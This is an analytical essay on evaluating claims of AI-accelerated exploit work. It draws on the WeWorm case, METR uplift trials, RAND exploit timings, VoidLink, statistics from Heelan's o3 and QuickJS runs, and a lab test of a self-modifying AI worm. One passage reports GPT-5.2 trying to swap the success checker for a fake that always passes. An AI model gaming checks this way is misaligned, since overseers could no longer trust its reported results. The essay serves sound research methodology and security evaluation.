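Equal skill matters because Calif's engineers would probably beat an average team even if neither had AI. The target matters because one app can take far longer to break than another. The stopping point is easier to overlook, but it matters because a spy agency wants an exploit that keeps working on many phone models, while Calif's only had to work on the phones in its demo. If the months people remember were spent on the agency's kind of exploit, part of the apparent speed-up comes from Calif's job being smaller.

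The team without AI should keep all its other tools. Long before language models, security researchers had powerful automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. If the team had to work without them, the comparison would credit AI with what a fuzzer can do.

The team without AI might never finish. A failed attempt has no finishing time, but leaving it out would make the baseline too short and understate the speedup from AI. A better test sets a deadline, say 60 days, and reports how many teams in each group met it as well as how long they took.

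### How much the baseline changes the answer

Nobody has run that test for WeWorm, so readers can only try different baselines. In this table, 1 means no difference, and anything lower means the project with AI took longer.

| Assumed time without AI | 9 days with AI | 19 days with AI | 41 days with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 days | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 60 days | 6.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 90 days | 10 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
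| 180 days | 20 | 9.5 | 4.4 |

"Months" means at least two, so Calif's account fits a speed-up of anywhere from 1.5 times to 20 times or more. The 30-day row is there because people may remember a hard project as taking longer than it did. If a good team could have done the job in a month, AI might have saved three weeks or nothing.

Both durations in the ratio also have to be counted in the same kind of days. Calif's nine days are probably working days, while people who say a project took months usually mean calendar months. Ninety calendar days contain about 64 weekdays, so counting only working days would reduce the tenfold speed-up to about sevenfold.

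Calif also says the older team was larger, which makes the saving in labour bigger than the saving in time. Suppose the older project took 90 days, WeWorm took 19, and everyone worked every day on both. The table shows how many times less labour WeWorm would have needed.

| People on the project with AI | Older team of 6 | Older team of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 16 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 9.5 |

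The calendar speed-up is 4.7 in every cell, so Calif could report a much larger speed-up than its dates suggest just by counting person-days instead.

If a larger team needed 90 days, a team of Calif's size would probably have needed longer without AI, so the calendar figures may understate how much AI helped. How much longer is hard to guess, because people can split up some exploit work, such as searching different parts of an app, but not all of it, such as debugging a single crash.

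### How well people judge the time they save

Calif's baseline appears to rest on experienced people's judgment of how long the work used to take. Trials with software developers give some idea of how wrong such judgments can be.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes two trials it ran. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but after the trial the developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

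That mistake inflates a developer's estimate of the time needed without AI by about half. A task that needed 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% will conclude that the task would have taken 149 minutes without it. If Calif's engineers made an error of the same size, the work would have taken them about 60 days without AI, not 90, and finishing in 19 days would be a speed-up of 3.2 times instead of 4.7. That would weaken the claim but not refute it.

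The slowdown result is out of date because it came from the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI. The 47 new developers' tasks took 4% less time. Both confidence intervals include no effect, and METR calls the data an unreliable signal.

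Much of the trouble came from developers who no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured.

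Developers who ran AI agents also found it hard to record their time, because they worked on something else while an agent was busy. A security firm that runs several agents at once would have the same difficulty, even if it tried to report its hours honestly.

Neither trial provides much evidence of how far AI speeds up exploit work. The developers were changing projects they already knew well, where an assistant has less to add, while Calif was attacking another company's app. An exploit also either works or doesn't, so a team can run many copies of a model and keep whatever succeeds. A change to an open-source project has to be readable and fit in with the rest of the project, which takes a person time to judge. These differences suggest that AI may help exploit writers more than it helped METR's developers, though checking the AI's false alarms could use up some of the time it saves.

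METR is considering other designs, including shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that each participant does either with AI or without it. Fixed tasks would suit exploit work best, because the testers could choose the target and the stopping point. But if security experts have come to rely on AI as these developers have, few of the best will agree to spend months without it. Records from before 2023 may then be the best baseline available.

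### Exploit times before AI

Some of those records are public. For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on more than 200 exploits from an anonymous source they call BUSBY. The exploits date from 2002 to 2016 and used zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that had no public fix. Ablon and Bogart believe the collection is fairly typical of what a sophisticated state might hold, so it comes from roughly the kind of group Calif seems to have in mind.

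For the 159 exploits with both dates available, the median time from a researcher finding the flaw to the exploit fully working was 22 days. Fifty exploits took a week or less, 71% took no more than 31 days, and 10% took more than 90. The quickest took a day and the slowest 955 days.

WeWorm's Android exploit was ready seven days after Calif's engineers learned of the bug. That is about three times as fast as BUSBY's median, but nearly a third of BUSBY's exploits were ready at least as quickly, without any help from language models. Going from flaw to exploit in a week therefore doesn't by itself show that anything new has happened.

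The spread also makes comparisons between single projects unreliable. Two equally good teams, each working on one flaw from BUSBY's list, could easily have taken 6 and 37 days, the ends of the range that Ablon and Bogart give for most exploits. Anyone who credited AI with the difference would wrongly conclude that it had made the work about six times faster.

BUSBY's records don't show how long it took to find the flaws, so Ablon and Bogart asked six teams, companies and individuals with experience of the work. One company said it searched for about a month on average and rarely for more than two. Another put the search at two to three weeks. Adding a month of searching to the median of 22 days gives about 52 days for one exploit.

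WeWorm needed two exploits, one for Android and one for iOS. By the same rough estimate, a developer writing one after the other would have needed 74 days, before any work on making the worm spread. So Calif's "months" is quite plausible. The data give less support to "a larger team", because Ablon and Bogart's cost estimate assumes a single developer. They estimate that a typical exploit takes about 37 working days of labour, which costs roughly $30,000 at a salary of $150,000 plus overheads.

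That estimate leaves out failed searches and abandoned exploits. Ablon and Bogart also mention a team whose researchers each delivered about four fully working exploits a year, or one every 91 days. This may be the better baseline for measuring how much AI increases a security firm's output, because it includes time spent on dead ends. A firm could calculate a comparable figure by dividing the number of exploits it finished in a year by the number of people working on them.

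There are good reasons not to lean too hard on the 22 days:

- The days are calendar days. Researchers sometimes put a flaw aside for months and came back to it when a customer asked.
- BUSBY's exploits had to be fully functional, and some customers wanted them to work on several versions of a product. Two took at least two years because they were unreliable. One of those kept working in the lab but not outside it, and a lab demo is all that Calif has shown.
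- All the data came from one source, whose researchers often attacked the same kind of software again and again and could reuse parts of earlier exploits.
- In the breakdown of 127 exploits, the most common platforms are Windows and Linux, and there is no separate category for phones.
- The newest exploits are now about ten years old, and software makers have added many protections since.

New protections don't always slow experts down for long. When software makers began to protect one region of a program's memory, BUSBY's developers moved to another, and Ablon and Bogart found no change in how long the developers needed. But getting past a modern defence can require an additional exploit, so the median development time for a current phone is probably longer than 22 days. If so, WeWorm's seven days are more impressive than a comparison with the old figures suggests.

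### Timing professionals now

A more recent approach is to time paid security professionals on offensive tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a 2026 study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professionals. With a budget of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert about three hours.

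This three-hour figure is a time horizon, a measure that METR developed. It grades a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human. It doesn't show how long the model needed, which could have been ten minutes or ten hours. Like AISI's range scores, it also doesn't show how much faster a professional would be with the model's help.

The evidence for human times in such studies used to be much weaker. In mid-2025, Sean Peters, who later founded Lyptus Research, published an earlier version of the work, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*. Peters (2025) acknowledges that its human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates and that all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions.

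Competitions usually record when the first team solved a puzzle. A reader objected that this is the fastest time in a group, not the time a typical expert needs, and Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, agreed. He added that it could be a major reason why his time horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software engineering. Using the winner's time makes the human baseline too short, so the AI looks worse. A baseline that a vendor estimates from memories of its hardest projects would have the opposite effect, so it helps to check whether a baseline is likely to be too short or too long before correcting for it.

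For its 2026 study *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus Research offered professionals paid work on tasks that matched their skills. Matching tasks to skills is the right choice for judging a claim about experts, since a specialist in phone software might be slow at breaking into a website. But when a study divides ten people among several specialities, only a few can attempt each kind of task, so one unusually quick person can shift the result.

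Human baselines are hardest to get for long tasks, because an expert who spends a month on one task costs as much as dozens who spend a few hours each. UK AISI says it has only a few baselines for the six longest tasks in its own cyber tests. Vendors make their claims about projects that last weeks or months, for which there are hardly any human times to compare.

Lin, Jones and colleagues held the target constant by having ten professionals and seven AI agents look for weaknesses in the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, so it beat at least nine of the ten professionals. This is strong evidence that an agent can compete with professionals on a live network. But the people and agents in this study competed, whereas at Calif they worked together.

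An uplift trial with experts is still missing. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) is an uplift study of people below expert level, so it can't supply a baseline for Calif's engineers.

### VoidLink and the 30-week plan

In one recent case, the comparison came from the attacker's own files. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) examines a large set of malicious programs for Linux. The developer had left source code, plans and test reports in an open folder on a server. The plans included a 20-week schedule for three teams, and Check Point Research says the finished code was presented as 30 weeks of engineering. But the earliest plan dates from 27 November 2025, and a test report from 4 December shows that the malware already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point Research concludes that one person probably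 directed the whole project and that an AI coding assistant wrote almost all of it.

Dividing 30 weeks by one gives a thirtyfold speed-up, and counting all three teams gives a ninetyfold saving in labour. Check Point Research doesn't publish either ratio, but it presents the 30-week schedule alongside the one-week figure, so readers can easily calculate both.

The schedule shouldn't count as a baseline, because an AI model wrote it. The three teams never existed, and nobody worked through the 30 weeks. A model asked for a multi-team plan may well produce 20 or 30 weeks because such plans often run that long. The developer then used the documents to tell the AI what to build and in what order, so it didn't matter whether a stage was supposed to last two weeks or two hours. Even an experienced manager's schedule would only be a forecast, which software projects often miss, and the AI's schedule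 is weaker evidence than that.

The start and end points don't match either. The developer gave the AI a small existing codebase, which it later rewrote completely, and a file of design ideas. It is unknown how long these took to prepare. The week also covers only the first working version. Check Point Research later saw VoidLink gain new components and a control system for its operator, so it wasn't finished on 4 December. A proper comparison would use the date the developer completed everything in the plan.

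The development time with AI is better documented than WeWorm's. The dates come from files that the developer never meant to publish, so the developer had no reason to make them look good. Somebody had also submitted a working copy to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, by early December, so outsiders can check those dates against the submission date.

Check Point Research also judges that work like this used to take coordinated teams. Its analysts study malware for a living, and they first took VoidLink for the product of a larger group. Their judgment deserves more weight than the AI's schedule, but like Calif's "months", it relies on experts' sense of what such work normally takes.

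The analysts then gave the developer's documents to a model and had it rebuild VoidLink one stage at a time. The result increasingly resembled the original, which is good evidence that AI could have written the code from those instructions. The analysts didn't time people doing the same work.

Check Point Research could still test the comparison fairly cheaply. Each stage of the plan lists the features the code must have and the tests it must pass, so it is already clear when a stage is finished. Check Point Research could give one stage to several programmers without AI and to several others with it, and record everyone's hours. The programmers would need to know security well, because Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) credits VoidLink's developer with deep security knowledge. The result would be a measured baseline for writing a lot of code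 from clear instructions, though it would apply much less to finding an unknown flaw in WeChat.

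## Estimating how often the result would happen again

Even if Calif published a solid human baseline showing that AI had cut the time needed for WeWorm by four-fifths, WeWorm would still be a single project, and Calif might have been lucky with it.

"Would it happen again?" can mean several things. A phone owner may want to know whether the finished exploit would work on the next call. Someone judging the AI needs to know whether the same people and models would produce another working exploit if they started over. Someone worried about other software needs to know whether those people and models would succeed against a different app. The answers can differ widely. An exploit that took a hundred AI sessions to produce might work on every call, and a team that could break into WeChat every month might fail against Signal.

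### Running the finished exploit again

A finished exploit's reliability is usually easy to measure. Calif says its exploit takes seconds, so before Tencent blocked it, the researchers could have called a test phone a hundred times in an afternoon and counted the takeovers. They have published no such count. Exploits for memory corruption often depend on where the app happens to put its data, so the same exploit may take over a phone on one call and only crash the app on the next.

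*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, explains that exploit buyers value stability because an attacker may get only one attempt. It describes a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine for which the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Claude Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time.

A worm can spread with a much less reliable exploit than a spy with one target would need. If every captured account called 100 friends and only 5% of the calls worked, each account would still capture five more, and the outbreak would grow quickly. The failed calls might crash a lot of phones and alert Tencent sooner.

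An exploit that works every time on one device may fail on another. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that rebuilding the Linux kernel with different settings would probably break the Linux exploits they describe, "for boring reasons". ExploitBench addresses part of this problem by replaying exploits with the program's data in different random places in memory, so an exploit that relies on one fixed arrangement fails. Calif showed WeWorm on only two phone models.

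### What a few successes can show

Most announcements report one success and no failures. Even if no failures went unreported, one success in one attempt is weak evidence about the success rate. A process that worked only 2.5% of the time would still have a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

The table gives 95% confidence intervals, a standard way of showing which success rates are compatible with a result. Each interval excludes rates so low that a result this good or better would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that a result this poor or worse would be just as rare.

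| Successes | Attempts | Success rates compatible with the result |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 16% to 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 0 | 3 | 0% to 71% |
| 10 | 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 8 | 100 | 4% to 15% |

The WeWorm demonstration showed two takeovers in a row. With so few, the exploit might work on only one call in six, even if Calif filmed its first try.

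Having only a few runs also makes it hard to compare models. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports three runs of each model on flaws that Anthropic had already made public in five programs. Claude Opus 4.6 found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 never found it. If the three successes had fallen at random among the six runs, all three would have gone to the same model one time in ten. Opus 4.6 is therefore probably better at finding this flaw, but a few more runs could change that conclusion. Vidoc Security sells security tools and wanted to show that public models are good enough, so it deserves credit for publishing GPT-5.4's failures and four sets of runs, on two other programs, that it counts as only partly successful.

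The intervals assume that the team reported every attempt. If a team tries 20 targets with a 10% chance on each, it has an 88% chance of at least one success to announce. Even with a 1% chance on each, it has an 18% chance. Likewise, if 50 firms each tried one target with a 10% chance, about five would succeed, and the public would see those successes but not the failures.

Calif says it is studying other messaging apps but doesn't say how many it tried before WeChat. If WeChat was the only success among five apps, success rates from 0.5% to 72% would be compatible with that result.

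A long record of successes helps somewhat in estimating how often a vendor could repeat a result. Luck on a single project can't explain Calif's 30 write-ups between March and July. If its success rate were only 10%, it would have had to try about 300 targets, or roughly two a day. That would be implausible for a small team working by hand, but much less so for one that leaves AI agents searching overnight. Calif's rate is probably well above 10% on the targets it selects, though outsiders can't calculate it without knowing how many attempts failed.

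### One hundred runs on a Linux flaw

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Heelan (2025) tested o3, then a new OpenAI model, on a flaw he had found by hand in the Linux kernel's code for sharing files over a network. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code containing the flaw, told it which type of memory error to look for, and asked it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He ran the same request 100 times and counted the failures.

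o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66, and raised 28 false alarms. These counts add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.

The interval for 8 in 100 is about 4% to 15%, wide enough to change how many runs a team should plan for. At the measured 8%, a team would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once. At 4% it would need 74, and at 15% only 19. Someone would also have to check the results, because only 8 of the 36 flaws reported in the original 100 runs were the right one.

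Heelan also ran two older Claude models 100 times each. Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw three times and Sonnet 3.5 never did. He describes o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but a gap at least as large as the one he saw would appear about one time in five even if the two models were equally good. The evidence that o3 is better than Sonnet 3.5 is much stronger.

When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code instead of 3,300, it found the same flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 30, so the extra code probably made the flaw harder to find. A vendor that gives the AI only the relevant code may therefore report a success rate several times higher than the AI would achieve on the whole program.

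In a report from one of the other runs on the larger body of code, Heelan noticed a similar flaw that he hadn't known about. The flaw was real and became CVE-2025-37899. It would have been accurate to announce only that AI had found an unknown flaw in Linux, but Heelan also disclosed that there were about 50 useless reports for every useful one.

Heelan argues that a low success rate doesn't matter much if a program can check the answers automatically, because the team can discard the failures. This is a good argument for exploits, but it was much weaker for o3's reports in 2025, because he had to read them himself.

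### Newer models and harder tasks

Models improved a lot in the following months. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 that had to write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. The agents produced more than 40 exploits and solved most of the tasks in under an hour. Heelan published his code and the agents' raw output, and Heise's *AI and Security* contrasts this favourably with "Trust me, bro" reports about Chinese attackers.

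Heelan writes that GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and that Opus 4.5 solved all but two. According to his technical write-up, *Anamnesis*, Opus 4.5 failed one of the two in all ten runs, and Heelan never gave it the other, the hardest, because it had struggled with similar tasks. A reader of the first claim would probably think it had tried both. Ten failures in ten runs are still consistent with a success rate of up to 31%, and Heelan says that ten runs are too few to rank the models firmly.

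He also stopped three of the experiments once the model he was testing had succeeded in one run. Stopping early saves money but makes the success rate hard to estimate. Suppose many teams each have a 10% chance of success per run, stop at their first success, and report one success divided by the number of runs. Their average reported rate would be about 26%, because a team that succeeds on its first run stops and reports 100%.

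A success rate from repeated runs is only as reliable as the check that counts the successes. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 tried to replace part of the checking software with a fake that always reported success. Heelan caught this, but someone who trusted the automatic count might have missed it.

Heelan also cautions that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex as QuickJS. He would like AI companies to try their models on such targets and publish how many tokens they used and how many exploits they got, even if they got none.

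Cheng and colleagues reported something closer to this in May 2026, though for flaws that people had already found. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the final stage on 21 of 41 flaws. But a flaw counted if any of six attempts worked, and three of those attempts included extra prompts about the remaining budget. A model with a 20% chance at each attempt would have a 74% chance of at least one success in six, so that result doesn't mean a single attempt would work about half the time.

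ExploitGym, a larger benchmark, covers 898 known flaws in Linux, Chrome's JavaScript engine and many other open-source projects. With two hours per task and security protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, or 17%, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. Mythos Preview's total rises to 226 if break-ins through other flaws are included. The 157 better measures whether the model can exploit a given flaw, but an attacker would care more about the 226. Because the tasks cover so many programs, these results are better evidence about new targets than 100 runs on one flaw would be. However, they leave out the work of finding a flaw, and most real targets have their protections switched on.

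Many attempts can also be less informative than they look if they all succeed in the same way. Anthropic's 181 exploits in 250 attempts on Firefox may be an example. The security blog flyingpenguin claims that the success rate falls to 4.4% without the two most useful flaws. The model had five attempts at each of the 50 flaws, so if every attempt had used only its own flaw, leaving out two flaws would remove at most ten successes, and the rate would still be about 71%. If the 4.4% is right, the model must have used the same two flaws from many different starting points. The result would then be good evidence that Mythos Preview can exploit those two flaws repeatedly, but much weaker evidence about the other 48.

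### Fifteen outbreaks on one network

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, released their AI-driven worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4.

This is much better evidence than a video of one outbreak. The number of machines captured varied by about 3.9 from run to run. If this is a standard deviation, the long-run average on this network is probably between 21 and 25. The worm could alter its own code, so Guan and colleagues checked the machines directly instead of relying only on its logs.

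Some of their percentages use a smaller denominator than their descriptions suggest. They report that the worm captured 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities that the worm correctly identified. They also report that 44% of all exploitation attempts succeeded, but this is 346 out of only the 785 attempts in which the worm had already identified the right flaw. Out of all 954 attacks on a machine, 36% succeeded.

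Most of the worm's attacks did not succeed, but it did well overall because its copies retried machines that earlier attacks had failed to compromise, and each new attempt could take a different approach.

Persistence also explains the results on three machines with flaws that had become public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. It apparently captured each machine at most once per run, so with three machines in each of 15 runs, it would have captured them on 41 of 45 possible occasions, or 91%. The worm had access to public information about the flaws, including exploit instructions for two of them. The experiment therefore shows that a worm can quickly use newly published information, but not that it could have found the flaws itself.

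All 15 runs took place on the same network, so even many more runs there would reveal little about how the worm would do on other networks. Guan and colleagues had put at least one exploitable vulnerability on every machine. The network had no antivirus software, active firewalls or tools for detecting intruders, and every machine could reach every other. They chose these conditions to study how the worm reasons and adapts, and they say the results don't show whether it could find rare weak points in a well-defended network.

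If only one machine in ten had such a flaw, a worm that captured 70% of the vulnerable ones would get two or three of the 33. It might well get fewer, because it would waste time on machines it couldn't enter and have fewer captured machines to attack from. Defenders could also interrupt it, since the worm needed about five days to reach half the network.

In the network test's main experiment, all copies of the worm used a shared pool of graphics processors. A real AI-driven worm would have to install its language model on captured computers with suitable processors. Guan and colleagues tested that installation separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). They acknowledge that the worm may have spread faster in the main experiment than it would outside the lab.

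### The cost of the successful run

Leaving out failed attempts can make an attack look far cheaper than it was. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, in a run that cost under $50. But that was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost under $20,000. They point out that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

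The total is up to 400 times the cost of the successful run. For someone who wanted only that flaw, $20,000 is the fairer price. But the other runs produced several dozen more findings. If there were 40 findings in all and each was equally useful, the average cost would be about $500. Carlini and colleagues call the OpenBSD flaw the most critical they found, so it was presumably worth more than the average. None of these figures includes the wages of the people who checked the reports.

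Anthropic told each Mythos Preview agent to concentrate on a different file, so most of the agents in the thousand runs were looking in the wrong place. The result therefore doesn't show that each run had a one in a thousand chance of finding the flaw, which would give another thousand runs only a 63% chance of finding it again. Vidoc Security started its agents in the right file, and Opus 4.6 succeeded three times out of three. Much of the $20,000 therefore probably went on finding the right file. Vidoc Security spent less than $30 per file, but searching a thousand files at $30 each would cost $30,000.

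Heelan's hardest QuickJS task had a smaller gap. The successful run cost about $50 and took just over three hours, but he was running four agents at once, so he estimates the true cost was closer to $150.

Failures and rejected targets can be as informative as costs. Carlini and colleagues say that several thousand scans of the Linux kernel found many flaws that could be triggered remotely, but that Mythos Preview couldn't exploit any of them. In another test, they gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those, and Anthropic described two of the exploits in detail. A reader who saw only those two descriptions wouldn't know how many attempts had failed, but can work out from the other numbers that at least 21 of the 100 flaws led to an exploit.

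### What someone else would need to repeat it

An outsider who wants to repeat an AI result may find that the model has changed or is no longer available. Schneier notes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations. The main experiments in the preprint *ExploitGym* used trusted-access programmes with the models' safeguards disabled, so an ordinary customer who ran the same tasks might only get refusals.

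A failed attempt to repeat the result is hard to interpret. The original team may have been lucky, the AI company may have updated the model, or a new safeguard may have blocked the work. Success with a newer model is also weak evidence that the old one could do it, particularly if the flaw is now public. On some known Linux flaws, for example, Mythos Preview referred to exploit explanations that other people had published.

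The original team can make these problems much smaller by recording:

- **The model version and settings.** A product name isn't enough, since AISI got different results from two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. Heelan also used a higher reasoning setting for his hardest task than for the others.
- **The harness.** The record should include any files that tell the AI where to look. Vidoc Security's harness had the model divide each file into sections and then gave each section to a separate agent.
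- **The budget per attempt.** Heelan allowed 30 million tokens for most tasks but 60 million for the hardest, which took 50 million. Under the usual limit, the successful run would have counted as a failure.
- **The number of attempts.** The count should include failed and abandoned runs.
- **The stopping rule.** Readers need to know whether the team chose the number of runs in advance or stopped when something worked.

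The team should also keep a copy of the software it attacked and the program that checked for success. Heelan deleted his file of Linux code before writing up the o3 test and had to recreate it. He believes the new file is effectively identical, but he didn't rerun the experiment.

Downloadable models are easier to retest because a saved copy doesn't change. Guan and colleagues used one for their worm, but they haven't named it and are withholding the harness to make misuse harder. They are working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request access. Until that exists, nobody else can repeat the 15 runs.

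Calif is also withholding WeWorm's details, but it could measure how often its AI finds the flaw. If it still has the same models, skills and version of WeChat, it could run the search ten more times and publish only the number of successes, which would reveal nothing about the flaw. Eight out of ten would put the success rate between 44% and 97%, which is a wide range but would rule out a fluke.

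## How disclosure rules shape what outsiders can see

A security firm that finds a dangerous flaw has good reason to keep the details secret until people are protected, but this secrecy stops outsiders from checking the firm's claims. Calif withheld WeWorm's technical details when it announced the worm. Whether that should worry readers depends on the customs and laws for reporting flaws, some of which changed in late 2026.

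### From private report to publication

Most security firms practise **coordinated disclosure**, which means reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. In outline, and largely as Cyber Defense Magazine describes it, the process has five steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately, usually with a proof of concept, which is a small demonstration that the flaw is real.
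2. The maker does triage, meaning that it checks the report, decides how serious the flaw is and estimates when a fix will be ready.
3. The maker writes the fix and asks the researcher to confirm that it works.
4. If the deadline passes without a fix, the researcher may publish anyway.
5. Otherwise the maker releases the fix, often with an advisory, and the researcher publishes the technical details.

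The agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo, and it depends mostly on trust. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns volunteers that a private advisory on the code-hosting site GitHub has no field for an embargo date, so they have to agree on a timeline with whoever reported the flaw.

Some researchers prefer full disclosure, which means publishing everything at once without warning the product's maker. Hackaday reports that a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse did this to Microsoft in November with a Windows flaw called SignDrop. Anyone, including criminals, can then test the researcher's claims immediately.

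Non-disclosure is the opposite approach, where the finder keeps the flaw secret indefinitely. The source of RAND's 200 exploits did this to keep them usable. Contracts can also impose secrecy. Cyber Defense Magazine notes that companies' reward schemes for researchers often include non-disclosure agreements, so a proof can stay secret long after the fix. Anthropic also required the organisations testing Mythos to keep their findings confidential at first. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, the company relaxed this requirement after critics said it could leave smaller organisations exposed.

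### The 90-day deadline

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for unknown flaws, did much to make 90 days the usual deadline for fixing a flaw before its details are published, because it worried that makers were taking too long to release fixes. Google Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 flaws handled since February 2015. Makers fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period, so Project Zero published 60 without a fix.

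From 2021, Google Project Zero followed a 90+30 rule. If a product's maker released a fix within 90 days, Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, to give users time to install it. *90+30 policy* gives an example in which a fix on day 47 leads to publication on day 77.

In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial of early notices. About a week after reporting a flaw, it would publish the product, its maker, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, says the main aim was to alert companies that build other firms' components into their products and must pass the fixes on to their own users.

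Early notices also help people check a claim later, because they publicly record the report's date before the outcome is known. A notice about WeWorm would have appeared around 31 July. Instead, the public record of the 24 July report is a timeline that Calif published in September.

Willis called the notices "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", but that is harder to believe now than it was in 2025. An AI agent can search an app overnight, so just learning which app has a serious flaw could save an attacker a lot of time.

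### When silence starts to count

During an embargo, outsiders can't tell a real flaw from an exaggerated one. Silence before a fix is very weak evidence against the vendor, because an honest vendor would be silent too. Once the software's maker has released a fix and users have had time to install it, an honest vendor has less reason to stay silent, and readers can reasonably start to question why details are still missing.

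The usual deadlines roughly indicate when that point comes. Ninety days after Calif's report was 22 October. If the app updates of 21 August counted as a fix, Project Zero's rule at the time would have allowed publication on 20 September. Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt*, a list of its write-ups with entries up to 29 October, contains no technical account of WeWorm.

Calif isn't bound by Project Zero's rule, and it has a good reason to wait, because publishing the WeChat flaw could point attackers towards similar weaknesses it is studying in other apps. But it hasn't named the conference where it plans to present the details, so outsiders don't know when to expect them. It would be fair to wait several more months, then become more doubtful if Calif gives neither a talk nor an explanation. Tencent has confirmed the flaw, so the doubt should mainly affect claims that rest on Calif's word alone.

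A maker's silence is harder to interpret, because the maker may not want the flaw discussed. Hackaday describes a flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi software that lets a nearby attacker take over a router. Broadcom quietly released an incomplete fix in 2018 and refused to assign a CVE identifier. Because Broadcom issues the identifiers for its own products, an outside coordination centre closed the researcher's case the same day it was opened. For the same reason, the lack of an advisory from Tencent is weak evidence against WeWorm.

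Outsiders can't yet check most of the flaws that Anthropic has found with AI and reported to maintainers. Anthropic (2026) says that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of them. It names the affected project only when a flaw's disclosure period ends, and until then publishes little more than a fingerprint of its report and a severity rating.

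Anthropic has kept details of some flaws private past its own deadline. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, criticised Anthropic for not updating its public ledger during the first three weeks. In mid-November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The extension may be sensible, since many maintainers are volunteers with more reports than they can handle, but it also means outsiders must wait longer to check Anthropic's work.

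### The order of events for WeWorm

Calif's timeline allows readers to compare its conduct with the usual steps.

| Date | Event | Days after the report |
|---|---|---:|
| 24 July | Calif reports the flaw to Tencent | 0 |
| 30 July | Calif completes the Android exploit | 6 |
| 11 August | Calif completes the worm | 18 |
| 21 August | Tencent releases app updates that mitigate the flaw | 28 |
| 28 August | Calif confirms that Tencent's servers block the exploit for all users | 35 |
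| 3 September | Calif sends Tencent its analysis and working exploits | 41 |
| 8 September | Calif and The New York Times publish | 46 |

Calif did well on the points that matter most to users. It reported the flaw the day after its engineers learned of it, and it went public 11 days after confirming that the exploit no longer worked. If it had waited to send a more impressive report with a finished exploit, Tencent would have learned of the flaw at least six days later.

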